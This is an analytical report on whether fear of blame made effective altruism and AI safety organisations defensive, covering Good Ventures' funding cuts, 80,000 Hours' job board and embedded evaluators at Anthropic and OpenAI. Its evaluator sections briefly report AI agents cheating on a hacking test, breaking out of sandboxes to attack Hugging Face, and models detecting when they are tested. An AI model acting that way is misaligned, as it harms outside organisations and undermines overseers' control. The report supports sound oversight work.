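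In the discussion under *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, one commenter called the sale the result of a "PR-management strategy" and denied that a cost-effectiveness analysis was behind it. The staff member who had evaluated the house for Open Philanthropy replied by describing the analysis at length. The evaluator said that past events had cost more to run than Open Philanthropy would now pay for their benefits, even ignoring the money tied up in the building, though the house would have easily met the funding bar used before November 2022. Whether it was likely to do better in future was a much closer call. The evaluator also considered whether Effective Ventures should keep the house with another donor's help. After comparing likely returns on property and shares, the evaluator concluded that selling was better.

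Publicity was among the ten most important considerations in this analysis but not among the top three. It mattered mainly because some organisations would not hold events in a house that might embarrass them. Practical drawbacks, such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, mattered more. On this account, the evaluator thought selling was the better choice for the mission, so the sale was not defensive.

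The evaluator also admitted that leaders, possibly including Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, would have examined a recommendation to keep funding the house more closely than usual and would have been more likely to reject it. The evaluator thought this expectation had probably affected how much time went into looking for ways to save the project. This supports a milder version of the charge, in which leaders' worries count against a grant without anyone forbidding it. Staff who expect a refusal put less work into the case, and the proposal ends up looking weaker than it might have.

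Berger did not regret that the grant fell below the new bar. He argued that if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected money halves, it was not spending aggressively enough before. He did regret not objecting to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had considered only the risk to Open Philanthropy, and had missed that an "effective altruist castle" would become a symbol of hypocrisy and harm people who had nothing to do with it. This concern was about bad publicity harming the mission, and Berger could have raised it in 2022 without foreseeing the fall of FTX. He added that organisations can easily become paralysed by worry about their reputation.

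Effective Ventures completed the sale in November 2025 for £6 million, less than it had paid. Civil Society's *Historic manor house sold by crypto-backed charity for under £6m* (2026) reported that the charity was winding down. The price is a poor guide to whether buying the house was sensible, since the charity attributed it to market conditions for country estates. One person whom Open Philanthropy consulted before the sale guessed in 2024 that continuing to fund the venue would look unwise by 2026 and quite wise by the early 2030s. If that guess is right, a critic who judged the funding decision by its results would reach opposite verdicts at those two times.

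### What did Good Ventures give up in 2024?

The exits of June 2024 are harder to attribute to a shortage of money, because Good Ventures expected to keep increasing its giving. It announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. By default, it would not enter new causes in the near term. It wrote that working across so many areas had overextended its leaders, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they were "more bought in" on. It took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and told grantees that it was not judging the value of their work. It also acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities for impact.

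Berger (2024), in *An update from Good Ventures*, shared the news on the EA Forum on 14 June and apologised to affected grantees. His example of a new area that staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures would not fund was research on whether "digital minds", such as future AI systems, could matter morally in their own right. He also warned that staff would need a stronger case for any grant that might take up much of Good Ventures' limited attention.

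Neither organisation published a list of the areas it would stop funding. Forum users pieced one together that included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp. Grants in those areas had supported much of Rethink Priorities' work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation, the Navigation Fund, agreed to support Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the group's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding.

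Good Ventures' limits on political funding became public more slowly. In November 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy grants, wrote that many guesses about what it would fund were wrong. A reader noticed that he had not said whether Good Ventures would fund right-of-centre work. Muehlhauser then confirmed that Good Ventures had said some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He described the boundary as fuzzy and far from the blanket refusal that critics alleged. His team considered work with conservative audiences especially urgent and regularly recommended it to other donors. He thought strong proposals were in short supply, since millions of dollars were available for them.

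On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to recommendations on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on humanity's long-term future, case by case. Staff thought this changed little in practice, because by then they were advising more donors who could fund such work.

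### What does Habryka say went wrong?

Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton interviewed Habryka for their podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025). His main claim was that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this restricted what Open Philanthropy could fund. He said a good project with little reputational risk might still not get money unless the low risk was obvious, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

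A programme officer may have a proposal that sounds strange in one sentence but turns out to be harmless after an hour's explanation. If the donor will give her that hour, she can explain it. Otherwise she has to reject the proposal, or recommend it and risk annoying the donor. A donor who is only slightly nervous could then have a very cautious foundation, because its staff would reject every doubtful proposal.

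Habryka made a broader charge in a comment after the exits. He wrote that Good Ventures had blacklisted loosely defined associations, and that "withdrawing from a cause" misdescribed this. An organisation linked to the wrong ideas could, he said, lose support for all its work, however good the rest of it was. By his account, Open Philanthropy could not say openly what would disqualify a grantee, because the explanation would itself annoy people, so grantees had to guess and would avoid anything doubtful. He thought few of the people who founded the AI safety field could still get Open Philanthropy's money for the work they considered most important.

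Habryka called all this speculation about behaviour that people have reasons to disguise, and he later revised parts of it. He conceded that the research groups ARC and METR had mostly been avoiding Open Philanthropy's money because of conflicts of interest, and he added two organisations he admired that it had funded fairly recently. Another commenter, noting that Open Philanthropy's website listed only two grantmakers for technical AI safety, thought the pattern was due less to a blacklist than to a small field with few exciting projects to fund. Habryka agreed that its technical grantmaking had been limited, but said it was still by far the biggest funder in the field.

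He is also an interested party. He lost funding, and he said in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that he considers Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world negative, even setting aside the constraints from Good Ventures. The hosts acknowledged that the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written reply, which the hosts read at the end.

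Berger had already supported Habryka on one point in March 2024, when he wrote that Tuna and Moskovitz were more involved than in recent years and that their views would now influence some decisions that staff would previously have made alone. After the exits, Habryka predicted that most staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial" part of their most valuable grants through Open Philanthropy. Berger accepted "non-trivial" but said that whether the change was "huge", as Habryka had called it, was a matter of judgment.

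But the timing fits several causes. FTX had collapsed a few months before the period Habryka describes, and ChatGPT had drawn reporters' attention to the money behind AI policy. Holden Karnofsky had also stepped down, leaving Berger as sole chief executive in 2023, and at least one commenter thought his departure explained the new caution. Habryka guessed that Open Philanthropy would be good for the world if Karnofsky still ran it.

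### How did Moskovitz explain the cuts?

Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, so his comments now appear as anonymous. The podcast's hosts identify him as the writer but warn that other commenters in the discussion are also anonymous. Many of his comments are recognisable because he writes as the donor.

He objected repeatedly to the phrase "PR risk". In comments that a listener collected under *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he called it an "unnecessarily narrow mental frame" and listed energy, attention, stress and political influence as more limited than money. He wrote that money had come to feel almost infinite to him and Tuna, and they had assumed that everything else was too. He said they had concentrated their cuts on areas somewhere in the overlap of "low conviction + highest pain potential".

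Two of his examples clarify that phrase. His political work made him anxious about retribution, but he believed in it and carried on. Even after long thought, he was less convinced that money should go to insects before chickens, cows or pigs, and he wanted someone who felt strongly about insects to take over. He stopped funding the insect work even though the political work was probably much more dangerous for him personally.

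Moskovitz explained that by reducing his "attack surface" he had partly meant attacks from effective altruists, who sent him private messages disputing the limits of what he funded. He declined to discuss specific decisions because he expected each detail to start a new argument, and summed up the forum's attitude as "give an inch, fight a mile". He preferred to be less legible, though many readers asked him for clearer rules.

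In 2019, Moskovitz's foundation made a grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin, but he said many people in the city still held the donors responsible and a public clarification barely helped. He concluded that outsiders would blame him for whatever his money eventually led to, even if others made the decisions in between.

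Part of Moskovitz's complaint was moral. He wrote that he did not want to wake up to find that he had paid to give a platform to "somebody I personally loathe". His concern was with the rationalists, the community around LessWrong, who believe in judging ideas separately from who holds them and what they are associated with. He believed this habit made room for people with extreme views, even at events that others hosted.

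Habryka guessed that the donors' strong opinions concerned things that could hurt their public reputation, or that were "weird" in ways that might place burdens on them. In a much-quoted reply, Moskovitz said this was basically right, though he thought the burdens also fell on the movement. He later withdrew the reply, saying readers had misunderstood what he was affirming. He had taken the part about weirdness to include burdens other than damage to reputation, and Habryka said that he too had meant more than publicity.

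### Which explanation fits the record?

The exits were defensive only if Moskovitz gave up work he thought better for the mission in order to avoid blame for sound decisions. The Boudin episode is a clear case of such blame, and Moskovitz's remarks about pain and attack surface suggest that avoiding blame was among his motives. The evidence is weakest on whether he thought the dropped work was better. He wrote that he believed the dropped areas were all valuable "in expectation", but he could have believed that and still ranked other work higher.

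Lost assets explain the 2022 pause much better than the 2024 exits, which came when giving was rising and Moskovitz himself described digital minds as a cheap field. A tighter budget may still have mattered indirectly. For years Open Philanthropy had struggled to find enough good grants to meet Good Ventures' spending targets, but according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Good Ventures was approaching the rate of giving needed to spend the founders' fortune in their lifetimes. Once a donor nears its target, each new cause has to displace something else, which is a good reason to stop adding causes but a poor reason to refuse the cheapest ones.

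The official reason was limited attention, which some readers considered a euphemism. One asked why digital minds should take so much more of the donors' time than technical AI safety. Limited attention can justify dropping a small programme, though. Suppose the donors must spend 40 hours a year on reading, meetings and replies to critics for a $2 million shrimp programme, and the same for a $20 million chicken programme. Even if each dollar does twice as much good for shrimp, the shrimp programme does only as much good as $4 million in chicken grants. If another programme on the scale of the chicken one needs those 40 hours, dropping the shrimp programme is the right choice for animals.

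But the donors spend some of those hours answering people who blame them. A donor who drops a programme to save that time for better work is serving the mission, even if the critics were unfair, while one who drops it because the arguments are miserable is protecting himself. Moskovitz listed attention and stress together, and he may not have been able to separate them.

**Low conviction** explains well why Good Ventures stopped funding work on insects, but not why it stopped funding work on digital minds. He said he regarded digital minds as within the circle of moral concern, and he hoped another donor would fund the work.

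**Moral disagreement** fits the break with parts of the rationalist community, but not the decision to stop funding work on shrimp. One listener argued that Habryka was treating a dispute about racism as a dispute about reputation, because it is easier to accuse an opponent of vanity than to argue about what is acceptable. Someone who refuses to fund views he finds repugnant is acting on his own judgment, even if the refusal also protects him. In the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, another commenter thought Moskovitz felt morally responsible for where his money went and did not trust Open Philanthropy to make those judgments for him.

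On digital minds, he argued that **bad publicity would harm the mission**. He feared that the research would encourage people to think AI safety was about machines becoming conscious and turning on humans, as in the *Terminator* films, when most of the dangers he cared about don't require either. Habryka doubted that the research would cause this problem. He thought that smart people would see why someone might study the question, and that some other major donors had come to the field because it was willing to take up strange questions.

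Moskovitz wanted someone else to fund the research, but if it would mislead the public about AI safety, it would do so whoever paid. A commenter similarly argued that other funders might be less careful about publicity, and that reporters already described venues Open Philanthropy did not fund as EA venues. Moskovitz said that having FTX as a second large donor had not protected him, because outsiders took him for another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. A new donor could relieve him of the work of defending the research and of some responsibility for it, but could do much less for the movement's image, though critics might find it harder to present everything as one billionaire's project.

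One commenter raised a strong objection to fear of blame as the main explanation. Most hostile coverage over the previous year had concerned AI risk and billionaire philanthropy, which Good Ventures kept funding. The areas it cut had received little press coverage, except perhaps Wytham Abbey. Moskovitz agreed that bad publicity would continue, and replied only that he came from the "less is less" school of PR.

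A donor who mainly wanted to escape blame would have cut AI policy first. Moskovitz accepted a great deal of criticism where his conviction was strong. However, past coverage is an imperfect measure of what a donor fears. Reporters had written few angry articles about shrimp or digital minds, but they easily could have, and a donor might drop those causes before that happened. The record fits a donor who would accept blame only for causes he firmly believed in.

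The right-of-centre exclusion shows how an adviser and a donor can together produce a defensive result that neither would recognise as defensive. Good Ventures declined to fund some right-of-centre work that Muehlhauser's team thought urgent. Habryka attributed this to Moskovitz's ties to the Democratic Party, though Moskovitz may simply have disagreed with the politics. If Habryka is right, the people who knew how good the proposals were did not make the decision, and the person who made it never had to compare them with the grants he approved.

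The 2025 reopening fits either view. Republicans had taken control of the White House and Congress that January, which made conservative contacts more useful to anyone trying to influence AI policy. A donor guided by the mission would have widened his support for that reason, and a donor afraid of blame would have done the same once he saw that refusing had become embarrassing too.

### How much harm can a cut of under 5% do?

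Open Philanthropy's giving passed $750 million in 2023. If Good Ventures' own total was close to that, 5% is at most about $37 million a year. A large field such as global health could recover from losing that much, but invertebrate welfare had few other donors, so the organisations working on it could lose most of their income when one foundation left. Good Ventures hoped that other donors would take over some of the work, and Berger invited them to get in touch. Neither published a list of the exits, so a willing donor might not have known which projects needed funding. One commenter argued for a slower exit because a dominant funder helps make a field dependent on it and so owes its grantees extra time to adjust.

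The 5% also covers only work that Good Ventures had been funding. It leaves out causes that staff had hoped to enter and proposals that nobody wrote because they expected a refusal. Habryka worried most about these. An AI policy group that gets most of its money from one foundation has a reason to avoid Republican allies if it suspects that the foundation dislikes them, even if its programme officer would be delighted by such alliances. Muehlhauser disputed the premise, pointing out that Open Philanthropy had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, and that many of its grantees worked with politicians of both parties. He also wrote that funders refuse dozens of requests and outsiders usually guess the reasons wrongly.

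Even wrong guesses can change what grantees do. Moskovitz told Habryka that, if Habryka's reading of people's feelings was correct, "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he had not intended it and would try to reduce it. He also stressed that, as far as he knew, Open Philanthropy had fired nobody over the dispute, and that many people there probably agreed with Habryka.

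## Have AI safety organisations pulled back from working with AI companies?

Two of the three episodes that brought blame on the field grew out of its ties to OpenAI. If that blame had made people afraid, we would expect them to have kept their distance from AI companies. Some did avoid some companies, but by November 2026 outside safety researchers were testing the companies' models far more closely than in 2023, and a few had desks inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

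Lab engagement, meaning work with, inside or for AI companies, takes five main forms: funding a company, sitting on its board, sending people to work there, testing its models under an agreement, and advising it on safety policy. These forms followed different trends after 2023.

### Money and board seats

Since Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million and got a board seat in 2017, no safety funder has announced a similar deal. Criticism of that grant may have discouraged funders, but the price of such a deal would have too. *What should you do next?*, a guide from the effective altruism careers charity 80,000 Hours, cites a 2026 announcement that OpenAI had raised $122 billion. That is about 4,000 times the grant, so a philanthropist with $30 million now has little to bargain with.

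Open Philanthropy also had a conflict of interest. Holden Karnofsky, who had held the OpenAI board seat, is married to Daniela Amodei, now the president of Anthropic. She owns equity in both companies, according to a note in 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). While Karnofsky helped run Open Philanthropy, paying either company for influence might have made his family richer. Critics would have been right to object to such a deal even if it turned out well, so avoiding one would not count as a defensive choice.

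Donors who want someone to watch the companies can pay outside inspectors instead. METR, a non-profit that measures what frontier models can do and how dangerous they are, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, more than twice the 2017 grant. OpenAI has also started to give money away. Its non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, advertised in 2026 for a programme officer to lead grants on technical AI safety. The advertisement ran on effective altruism's *Opportunities Board*, which suggests that the movement is still willing to deal with OpenAI. Safety groups that accept this money may be accused of letting the company buy their approval, the reverse of the 2017 complaint.

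Nobody from the safety field chose to leave OpenAI's board. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats in the deal that brought Sam Altman back. In March 2024 OpenAI added Altman and three new directors: a former head of the Gates Foundation, a former Sony lawyer and the chief executive of Instacart. OpenAI made these appointments, so they are not evidence of what safety organisations feared.

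People from the movement accepted a similar role at Anthropic. In September 2023 the company named the first members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of Anthropic's directors. One member was Zach Robinson, who was then running the American arm of Effective Ventures and still dealing with the aftermath of FTX. He had as much reason as anyone to fear another scandal at a company with close ties to effective altruism.

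### Why did 80,000 Hours stop listing most OpenAI jobs?

Many people in the field find work through the 80,000 Hours job board. In February 2024, one of the charity's staff still defended listing non-safety jobs at AI companies, arguing that some readers would learn more there than anywhere else.

That spring several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans, left the company. They said they had lacked support, and the team reportedly had not received the 20% of OpenAI's computing power it had been publicly promised. OpenAI then dissolved the team. In May the public learned that OpenAI had used financial pressure to get departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreements existed.

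80,000 Hours responded by limiting its OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. Some critics thought this did not go far enough. In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (2024) asked the charity on 3 July to drop the company altogether, arguing that OpenAI was manipulative and reckless and had failed to prioritise meaningful work on existential safety. He thought the charity should remove Anthropic's jobs too, though he found that case less clear.

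In the discussion of *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, the job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would prioritise existential safety, but he kept its remaining jobs listed. He argued that even a reckless company does not want competitors to steal its models, and that the world is better off if nobody steals them, so the people guarding them do useful work whatever the company's motives. He said he would stop listing a team if it published no relevant safety research for about a year or rewrote its goals to put less weight on safety.

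His critics answered that OpenAI had already broken clear promises, so its descriptions of safety jobs deserved little trust. One said it was irresponsible to refer people to OpenAI without warning them how it treated employees. Another argued that anyone suited to safety work at the world's most famous AI company would hear about the job anyway, while a listing might persuade someone undecided to apply. The manager rewrote the warning attached to the listings and said he would think about how to avoid implying an endorsement.

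80,000 Hours could most easily have avoided blame by removing OpenAI's job listing. If a thief had then stolen OpenAI's most dangerous model because the security team was short of good people, nobody would have traced the theft to a missing advertisement. If 80,000 Hours kept the listing and a recruit helped with something terrible, critics could easily find the page that sent them there. The manager kept the listing because he thought that was better, despite strong criticism, including one community organiser's threat to stop recommending the charity.

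His reason for rewriting the warning is less clear. He may have wanted to protect 80,000 Hours from blame, much as a nervous doctor orders an extra scan. But job-seekers needed to know about the non-disparagement agreements, so the warning was justified whatever his motive.

One commenter thought reputation should play no part in the decision. They argued that a job board gives readers a much clearer recommendation if it lists the most impactful jobs and says bluntly what is wrong with the employers than if it leaves out jobs its managers or funders don't want to be associated with. Another replied that casual readers would still get the wrong impression, and suggested separating the employers that 80,000 Hours was happy to stand behind from the rest. Both wanted readers to come away with true beliefs, but they disagreed about how much a disclaimer would help.

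### What does the case against working there rest on?

80,000 Hours also rewrote its general advice. It began the rewrite in May 2024 because events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for frontier companies (80,000 Hours and Koehler, 2024). The recommendation in the new version, posted that August, is "it's complicated".

According to the guide, a person in a safety or security job can reduce the risk of catastrophe even if the company increases it. Employees also have access to better models, more computing power and more contact with the people who write the rules than outsiders do. But most jobs at these companies, including sales and communications, mainly speed up the arrival of very powerful AI, which leaves less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours advises readers to avoid those jobs unless they trust the company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping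 them.

Safety work can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to control and therefore more useful, which arguably sped up the field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people disagree about which research does.

The guide rejects the argument that taking a harmful job makes no difference because another applicant would take it. Companies usually hire the applicant they expect to do the job best, so the next person would probably do it a little worse, which is better for the world if the job is harmful. The "no difference" argument matters for blame because it is the excuse an adviser would most naturally give after sending someone to a company that caused a disaster.

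*Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post, takes a harder line. It argues that no company has a workable plan for controlling AI smarter than humans, that one more researcher is unlikely to change this, and that a contract may stop a researcher from taking any important discovery elsewhere. These arguments don't depend on knowing how the companies turn out, so readers could accept them even if they had no fear of blame.

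Oliver Habryka, whose criticisms of Good Ventures came up earlier, distinguished between companies on similar grounds in June 2024. In a forum comment, he listed people and groups whose work he was grateful for, including only one team from a large AI company, Google DeepMind's alignment team. When a member of the team asked what they were doing right, Habryka answered that DeepMind did not seem to use them much to make the company look safe, and that they did not seem to be under the kind of non-disclosure terms he had seen at OpenAI and Anthropic. They had also made no major advances in AI capabilities, as far as he could see. He thought they took the hard part of the problem more seriously than OpenAI and Anthropic, which seemed committed to approaches compatible with scaling up as fast as possible. Much of his evidence was from before DeepMind's merger with Google Brain, Google's other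 main AI lab, and he worried that all this would get worse afterwards.

Anyone could check most of these claims before knowing whether a company would cause a disaster. A contract that forbids former employees to criticise their employer is a bad sign even if the company later does a lot of good. So these are judgements about the companies, and changing one's mind because of them is ordinary learning. Still, people who have been blamed for backing OpenAI may be quicker to notice its faults than a rival's.

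Anthropic has given critics some similar reasons. In September 2023 it promised to define its ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3, the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections, and Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not kept the promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did set ASL-4 thresholds, but these lacked the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised.

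Senior safety people kept joining Anthropic anyway. Karnofsky, who had received more personal criticism for the 2017 grant than almost anyone, went to work there in early 2025. He had family reasons to think well of the company, but he was not avoiding AI companies. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, announced the same move later that year in an essay that 80,000 Hours now recommends to readers considering such jobs.

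Others have moved out of AI companies. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. 80,000 Hours cites both to persuade current employees that their influence is rare and may soon disappear.

80,000 Hours has meanwhile moved further into AI. In July 2026 it announced, in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board*, that it would stop posting senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The job board's manager said that recent models had improved faster than he expected. A charity worried about its image would be much safer specialising in global health.

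### From informal tests to an incident investigation

Early outside testing was limited. The Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Its researchers said a reliable judgement would require access to the final version of the model and the chance to retrain it themselves, and they had neither. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had piloted only informal procedures with Anthropic, OpenAI and others, to correct a belief that it officially oversaw the companies and would raise the alarm about serious problems.

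Someone who feared blame would want to make that correction, because people would be furious to learn after a disaster that the inspector they had relied on never had the power to inspect. The correction was also true and useful. In the same period, a METR representative wrote that the companies' willingness to share access limited the work more than METR's own capacity did.

AI companies became more willing to work with safety organisations. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary testing agreements with the US government's AI Safety Institute. That November, the institute and its British counterpart published the results of their first joint pre-release test, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36% at apprentice level. In 2025 METR reviewed a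 pilot risk report by Anthropic, using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for dangers that included deceiving people and undermining oversight.

By early 2026 testers could see much more. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning the models write before answering, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing whether models scheme against their developers, continued to examine OpenAI's models before release, including GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to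 its *Scheming research*.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers to share. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and METR documented the attack alongside Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI.

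METR was investigating an embarrassing failure at OpenAI with OpenAI's cooperation. If it had understated the danger and another incident had followed, critics could have accused it of helping with a cover-up. If it had overstated the danger, OpenAI could have refused it access next time. METR had prepared for the work by publishing an outline in July of the questions such investigations should answer and the access they might need. Tom's Guide reported that by October it was also investigating Anthropic, because Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the real systems of outside organisations.

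### What do embedded evaluators get to see?

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month the leading companies signed a voluntary White House accord, agreeing to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Apollo Research had already been asking for embedded evaluators. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may do its worst damage while only the company is using it, and some models can tell when someone is testing them. The danger also depends on whether the company monitors everything the model does, which testing the model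 alone will not reveal.

Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same systems access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to a Reuters story published by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic could not veto METR's findings, but it could insist on narrow redactions, which METR could challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

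Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators published. Redactions soon affected METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR published its main conclusions freely, but reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers therefore have to take a good deal on trust, though METR was able to tell them that evidence had been removed.

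OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI announced pilots with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers.

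Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they did. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo called its right to explain publicly the limits on what it can publish an essential part of the deal.

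Many safety researchers were disappointed. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that credible groups had gained any access, but thought the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI had linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning the pledge, which he took as a sign that the company might be backing away from it.

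Some OpenAI staff may be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three employees for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Employees who keep quiet to avoid being fired aren't reacting to outcome bias, because they would be punished for talking before anyone knew whether it had done any good. But evaluators who can't hear from frightened staff may miss a danger and be blamed for it later.

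These arrangements differ from Open Philanthropy's 2017 deal, which gave Karnofsky a vote on the board. A chief executive can withhold information from directors, as Toner complained that Altman had. METR's staff at Anthropic probably know much more about the company than an outside director would, but they can't dismiss anyone or stop a model's release.

### Does anyone still advise the companies?

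In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic with its first Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards the company would need before building or releasing more dangerous models. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones within a year.

Evaluators used to give such advice mostly in private, but they now publish much of it, including their disagreements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

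METR took a risk by agreeing. If one of those models had caused a catastrophe, people would have quoted the word "low" against METR, and few would have checked what it could have known in the autumn of 2026. An evaluator that mainly feared blame would have declined to give an overall judgement, and could have used the redactions as a good excuse.

Apollo Research has been advising the companies on how to deal with evaluators. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the companies give their findings little weight in decisions. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter arguing that nobody should assess a company while doing other significant business with it. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already ran a joint business group with Anthropic.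 The letter's objection would apply even if Accenture did an excellent job, because readers of a favourable report could not tell whether the other business had influenced it.

### Blame for helping and blame for staying away

If an OpenAI model caused a disaster in 2027, after Apollo's four months there, critics would ask why Apollo missed the danger and let OpenAI advertise Apollo's name. If Apollo had turned OpenAI down, they would ask why the experts on scheming AI had refused the access it offered. Either criticism could be unfair if Apollo had made a sensible choice with the information it had.

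Fear of blame pushes people away from whichever choice they expect others to hold against them. That choice depends on who they are, and it is not always working with the companies. Hardly anyone notices when a funder quietly declines to invest in a company. But Apollo had publicly called embedded evaluators necessary only seven weeks before OpenAI announced its pilots, so a refusal from Apollo would have been conspicuous. A timid evaluator in that position might accept poor terms because refusing them would be embarrassing.

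Evaluators can protect themselves by publishing the limits of what they saw, and METR and Apollo both insisted on the right to do so. This information also lets readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report. It would be just as useful if nothing ever went wrong, so insisting on the right to publish it isn't defensive.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI the same week the groups joined its programme. The state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Groups that mainly wanted to avoid association with a company in trouble would have waited. However, politicians and company leaders had spent the autumn calling for outside evaluators, so accepting the work may also have been popular.

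## Has the rest of the AI safety field become quieter or more cautious?

METR and Apollo Research need access to AI companies for their work, so they cannot avoid attention. The rest of the field consists of student groups, training courses, research groups, lobbyists and smaller donors, most of whom could avoid attention if they wanted to. Since 2022, many of them have stopped calling themselves effective altruists, and some talk less about extinction. But people worried about AI have spent tens of millions of dollars on American elections, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have publicly asked for a way to slow the technology down.

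### Why do fewer people mention effective altruism?

The move away from the EA name began before FTX failed. In June 2022, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy advised people who recruit for work on existential risk (the danger of a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its future) to talk more about the risk and less about effective altruism. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) wrote that this advice may have been right at the time, but that he believed the FTX collapse and rapid progress in AI then sped up the change until it went too far.

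In March 2023, Alexander Berger invited a few people from Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism and other organisations to discuss whether the movement should recruit for particular causes instead of for EA. They met twice, and eight people filled in an anonymous survey. On average, they rated the damage to EA's brand 4.5 out of 10, where 5 meant moderate and 10 catastrophic. Seven of the eight wanted to avoid big media campaigns about EA for the foreseeable future.

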